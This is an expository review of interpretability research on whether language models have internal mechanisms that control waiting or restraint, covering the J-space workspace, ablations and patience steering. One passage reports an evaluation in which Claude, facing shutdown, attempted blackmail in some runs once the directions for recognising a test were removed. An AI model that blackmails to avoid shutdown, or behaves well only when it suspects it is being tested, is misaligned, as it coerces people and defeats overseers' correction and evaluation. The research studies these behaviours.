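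The figure for confidence may be biased, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labelled the texts. It may have been more likely to call a confident text overconfident if the answer was wrong, which would tie the label to accuracy. The low figures for the other behaviours may partly reflect question difficulty, because models express doubt and correct themselves more often on hard questions.

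Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight responses from Qwen3-4B to each of 250 mathematics problems. On the same question, responses with self-correction were more accurate than those without it, by 27 points in the reasoning version and 8 points in the ordinary one. This fits the idea that training improves the timing of self-correction, though it could also have improved the corrections themselves. Expressions of uncertainty made almost no difference to accuracy in the reasoning version, so more of them do not indicate better-controlled delay.

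The switch is the closest of the three candidates to a gate produced by training, but it chooses among many kinds of step, not just between answering and continuing. It could also be cached, because a model can learn to backtrack after certain patterns of text without predicting what backtracking will achieve. In the hybrid, the researchers built the gate. To show that the reasoning model has its own, researchers would have to find and silence the activations that determine when it takes each reasoning step. If it has one, the model should then answer immediately but still be able to carry out each step when told to.

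### A format for unspoken concepts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes a second candidate. Its framework comes from global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes in the human brain work separately and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them. The researchers looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models by searching for internal representations that a model could put into words.

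Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates what an activation tends to make the model say now or later. For each layer ℓ, it calculates

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at position *t*, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's list at the same position or a later one. The fraction describes how much a tiny change in the first list alters the second. The researchers average this effect over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. The average keeps a representation's general tendency to make the model say a word and removes effects specific to one text. Combining this average with the model's output stage gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

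Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at any point in a text. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of activations made up of a few such directions. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations and carries meaningful content only from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers.

In one example, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" became active, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed the answer as expected in 70 percent of 50 two-step questions.

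The effect came mostly from the J-space. In a further test with 90 two-step questions, the researchers averaged the activations each intermediate concept produced and split that average into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed 61 percent of the answers. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variation, changed 28 percent. That figure fell to 6 percent when they prevented the swap from altering the J-space in later layers.

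The J-space can also hold plans. In the only published example, a single couplet, Claude followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The word "fight" was already active in the J-space at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with "light" at every position, the line ended in "morning light" instead. The edit changed an earlier word to suit the new rhyme, which is the backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen didn't find in their Qwen-3 rhymes.

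### What survives without the J-space

To test the J-space more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues removed its ten most active directions at every position in a text. They spared any token among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they wouldn't just block the answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers. They compared the ablated models with the intact model, a model with random directions removed over the medium range of layers, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller intact model.

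On the two-step questions, accuracy was almost perfect in the intact model and close to zero under heavy ablation. Across a set of fourteen tasks, the damage was uneven:

| Little changed, even under heavy ablation | Fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Two-step questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | Recalling facts (TriviaQA) |
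| Judging sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Picking the odd one out | Summarising, translating and writing sonnets |

In the two remaining tasks, which used the same school-level mathematics problems, the ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model didn't have to hold the intermediate steps in the J-space once it had written them down. So the J-space doesn't seem necessary for using a delay to think, though the researchers told the model to reason and didn't test whether it would have chosen to.

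The random directions are a limited control because a random direction usually holds less of an activation than any of the ten strongest J-space directions, so removing it may do less damage just because it removes less. In a separate experiment on descriptions of experience, disturbances of equal size had little effect. The tasks the model could still do after the heavy ablation are also useful controls, because they show that the ablation didn't damage everything.

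The surviving tasks can't simply be classed as reflexes, however, because the form of the answer may explain some of the pattern. Most surviving tasks ask the model to choose an option, make a judgement or copy from a passage, while most of the impaired ones require it to produce new words. Fact recall is also hard to classify. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the model can recall simple facts without the J-space, yet the TriviaQA score fell below that of the smaller model.

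An experiment with foreign-language passages avoided some of these problems because all its tasks depended on the same information. After the model had read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages. The model evidently used one representation of the language to answer questions and another to continue the text.

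This is good evidence for deliberation on some tasks, since the J-space holds intermediate results and editing them changes the answer. It doesn't show that a module decides when to act. Many layers share the J-space as a way of representing information, and both a reason to wait and a reason to act can appear in it. Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified what determines which information enters it, and a controller could be involved there. They also found no clear evidence of separate specialised modules in the rest of the network.

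The researchers did locate part of the system more precisely, in the roughly 1 percent of attention heads in the relevant layers that are especially good at copying J-space content from one position to another. In one test, they added a concept to the activations and asked the model whether it detected one. Removing these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 percent, while removing random heads did not reduce it. Removing the copying heads changed the model's top choice of next token in ordinary text at only 5 percent of positions. The damage is selective, but it affects how information moves, and the researchers didn't test whether these heads also affect waiting.

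### Holding back a word or an action

None of the fourteen tasks let the model choose between acting and waiting. A smaller experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer. They gave the model a sentence that implied a concept, such as one about a trip that included croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it to name the country in one question, and a country the sentence was not describing in another. To answer the second question, the model has to avoid the obvious response.

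The researchers then removed the direction for the implied concept, here "France", from the early layers of the J-space. The model could still name the country, but it became about five times as likely to answer "France" when it should have avoided it. Removing the direction from the late layers made "France" a less likely answer to both questions. Removing another concept of the same kind from the early layers had a much smaller effect on avoidance.

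The removed part was information about France, and a model can't deliberately avoid a country without representing which one to avoid. Removing it released the default response and left naming intact, as removing a component that restrains the response might. But the researchers had to remove a different direction for a different sentence, so they hadn't found a component that restrains responses in general.

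In another experiment, the model played an email assistant that discovered an affair by an executive who planned to shut it down. The unmodified Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and its reasoning stated that the situation was a test in 71 percent of them. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", its reasoning mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

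The model therefore abstained partly because it recognized that this was a test. But changing what the model treats as true can make an action more likely without disabling any mechanism of restraint. The model still refused in the large majority of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds, so the directions were far from the only thing holding it back.

Gurnee and colleagues also describe a signal that resembles the conflict monitor in Sripada's account of self-control. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two options, then forced its response to begin with the one it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" became strongly active in its J-space, yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for the forced choice. When they forced it to begin with a factual error, "BUT" was much weaker, but the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. If "BUT" activity controlled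 whether the model stopped, it should have stopped or corrected itself more often after the forced choice than after the factual error.

A choice between two buttons, A and B, provides a clearer candidate. The prompt described the last result as good or bad and instructed the model to repeat its choice if the result was good or switch if it was bad, replying with one letter. Words for repeating were active in the J-space when the result was good, and words for switching when it was bad. Swapping them reversed the reply in both cases. An internal variable therefore determines which action the model takes, and the words that represent it differ from the letter the model outputs. The same design could test waiting if one letter meant taking the marshmallow, the other meant waiting, and the two meanings were swapped from trial to trial.

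The J-space results best fit a learned plan with no gate. They count against a purely cached response in tasks where editing an intermediate concept changes the answer, and nobody designed the J-space into Claude. If a model waits because of a calculation in the J-space, removing the J-space's contents should stop the waiting but also damage other multi-step reasoning. Removing a distinct controller would have to affect waiting more selectively.

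### A direction for patience

Steering can make a language model more or less patient when it chooses between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, as in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Such a steering direction has a location in the model and affects a choice about deferral. It could work by restraining an impulse to take the earlier sum or by changing how much the model values the later one.

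The equation that Tak and colleagues fitted to such choices can help distinguish several possibilities. It makes the log-odds of choosing the later sum equal to $b_0 + b_d\,d + b_p\,r$, where *d* is the delay and *r* is the premium for waiting. The model is equally likely to choose either sum when

$$r = -\frac{b_0 + b_d\,d}{b_p}$$

Suppose $b_0$ is 0, $b_d$ is −0.02 per day and $b_p$ is 2. The table shows the premium needed for indifference before steering and after two kinds of steering. One halves $b_d$ to −0.01 per day, and the other adds 0.2 to the log-odds of "later" at every delay. The numbers are invented to show the pattern.

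| Delay | Before steering | Cost of each day halved | Constant push towards "later" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5% | 2.5% | −5% |
| 30 days | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| 180 days | 180% | 90% | 170% |

Halving the penalty for delay moves the indifference point furthest for long delays. It changes how the agent values delayed rewards, just as a higher discount factor would. The waiting-table agent would also wait more after such a change, even though it has no impulse to restrain. A constant push moves every indifference point by the same amount. At five days, it would even make the model accept 5 percent less money to receive it later, which even a perfectly patient agent would not do.

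Even a constant push would not establish control, because the direction might only favour the word "later" or the option that comes second. An experimenter would need to vary the wording and the order. A direction for patience should also work across contexts. If it changes choices about money but not about other rewards, it isn't general even within this kind of task.

Evidence of control would also have to show that something overrides a default. In the chess network Leela, some correct moves ranked first in the middle layers but not in the last ones. An experimenter could measure a language model's preference after each layer and look for cases where it favors the sooner reward at first and the later one by the end. If the direction exerts control, removing it should restore the sooner choice in those cases and have little effect where the model favored the later reward throughout. If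 the direction changes valuation, removing it should shift choices where the model is nearly indifferent, whether or not its preference reversed between layers.

Removing a direction is an important test because adding one can create patience through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. The model also makes only one written choice, while the marshmallow agent has to choose to wait at each of twenty steps. A direction that changes the written choice might have no effect on an agent that gives in at minute 17.

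Cached waiting could explain a successful steering result, because the direction may strengthen a stored response to offers of later rewards. A learned plan could also explain it, if the direction changed the values the agent assigns to outcomes. Steering alone can't distinguish these explanations from a gate. It also doesn't show that training built a controller, because the experimenter adds the direction from outside.

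### Removing one part and testing several kinds of deferral

Most of these experiments look for a component and test it within one kind of task. A stronger test would identify the component using one form of deferral, such as choices between sums of money, and then remove it while the model performs other forms. These could include the marshmallow task with changing rewards, deciding whether to speak in a conversation, and mathematics problems where the model chooses how long to reason.

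Researchers could use the paired tasks that Liu and colleagues built to help measure selective loss in open-weight models, whose activations they can edit. If a model has a distinct controller, removing it should leave the model's score on tasks that call for action almost unchanged and push its score on tasks that call for abstention towards zero. General damage would lower both scores. If the model instead began to fail only where two records conflict, the removed part probably compared records, and researchers would learn little about restraint in general from its loss.
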